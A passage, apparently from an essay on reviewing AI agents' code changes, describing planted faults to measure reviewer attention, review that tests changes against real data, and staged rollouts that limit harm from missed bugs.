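A team can measure reviewers' attention directly by planting faults. It inserts a known fault after the agents have approved a change, so that they can't remove it first, and blocks the merge until somebody has taken it out. Airport security does the same when it adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans. Even ten planted faults are informative. A reviewer who catches 20 percent of faults has a 97 percent chance of finding fewer than five of the ten, while one who catches 60 percent has a 17 percent chance. The faults have to resemble the ones agents miss,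 or the team will measure how well its reviewers spot obvious mistakes. Reviewers should also know that the practice exists, since testing them secretly could damage trust more than it improves attention.

Both of Manji's engineers said their reviews helped when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or extreme values. One ran a new test five times and it failed three times, although it had passed in the automatic checks. They thought they had added little when they only read the changed lines or confirmed what the checks already showed. Two people's impressions are weak evidence, but they suggest asking reviewers to try something the agents haven't, rather than to read the same lines again.

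A team can also limit the harm done when reviewers miss a bug. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more freedom, more than half of the answers were requests for agents whose actions are limited, visible or reversible. The shop could switch on the new retry code for 1 percent of its customers and compare charges with orders for a day. If every reviewer had missed the double charge, only a few customers would need refunds, rather than everyone whose payment timed out.
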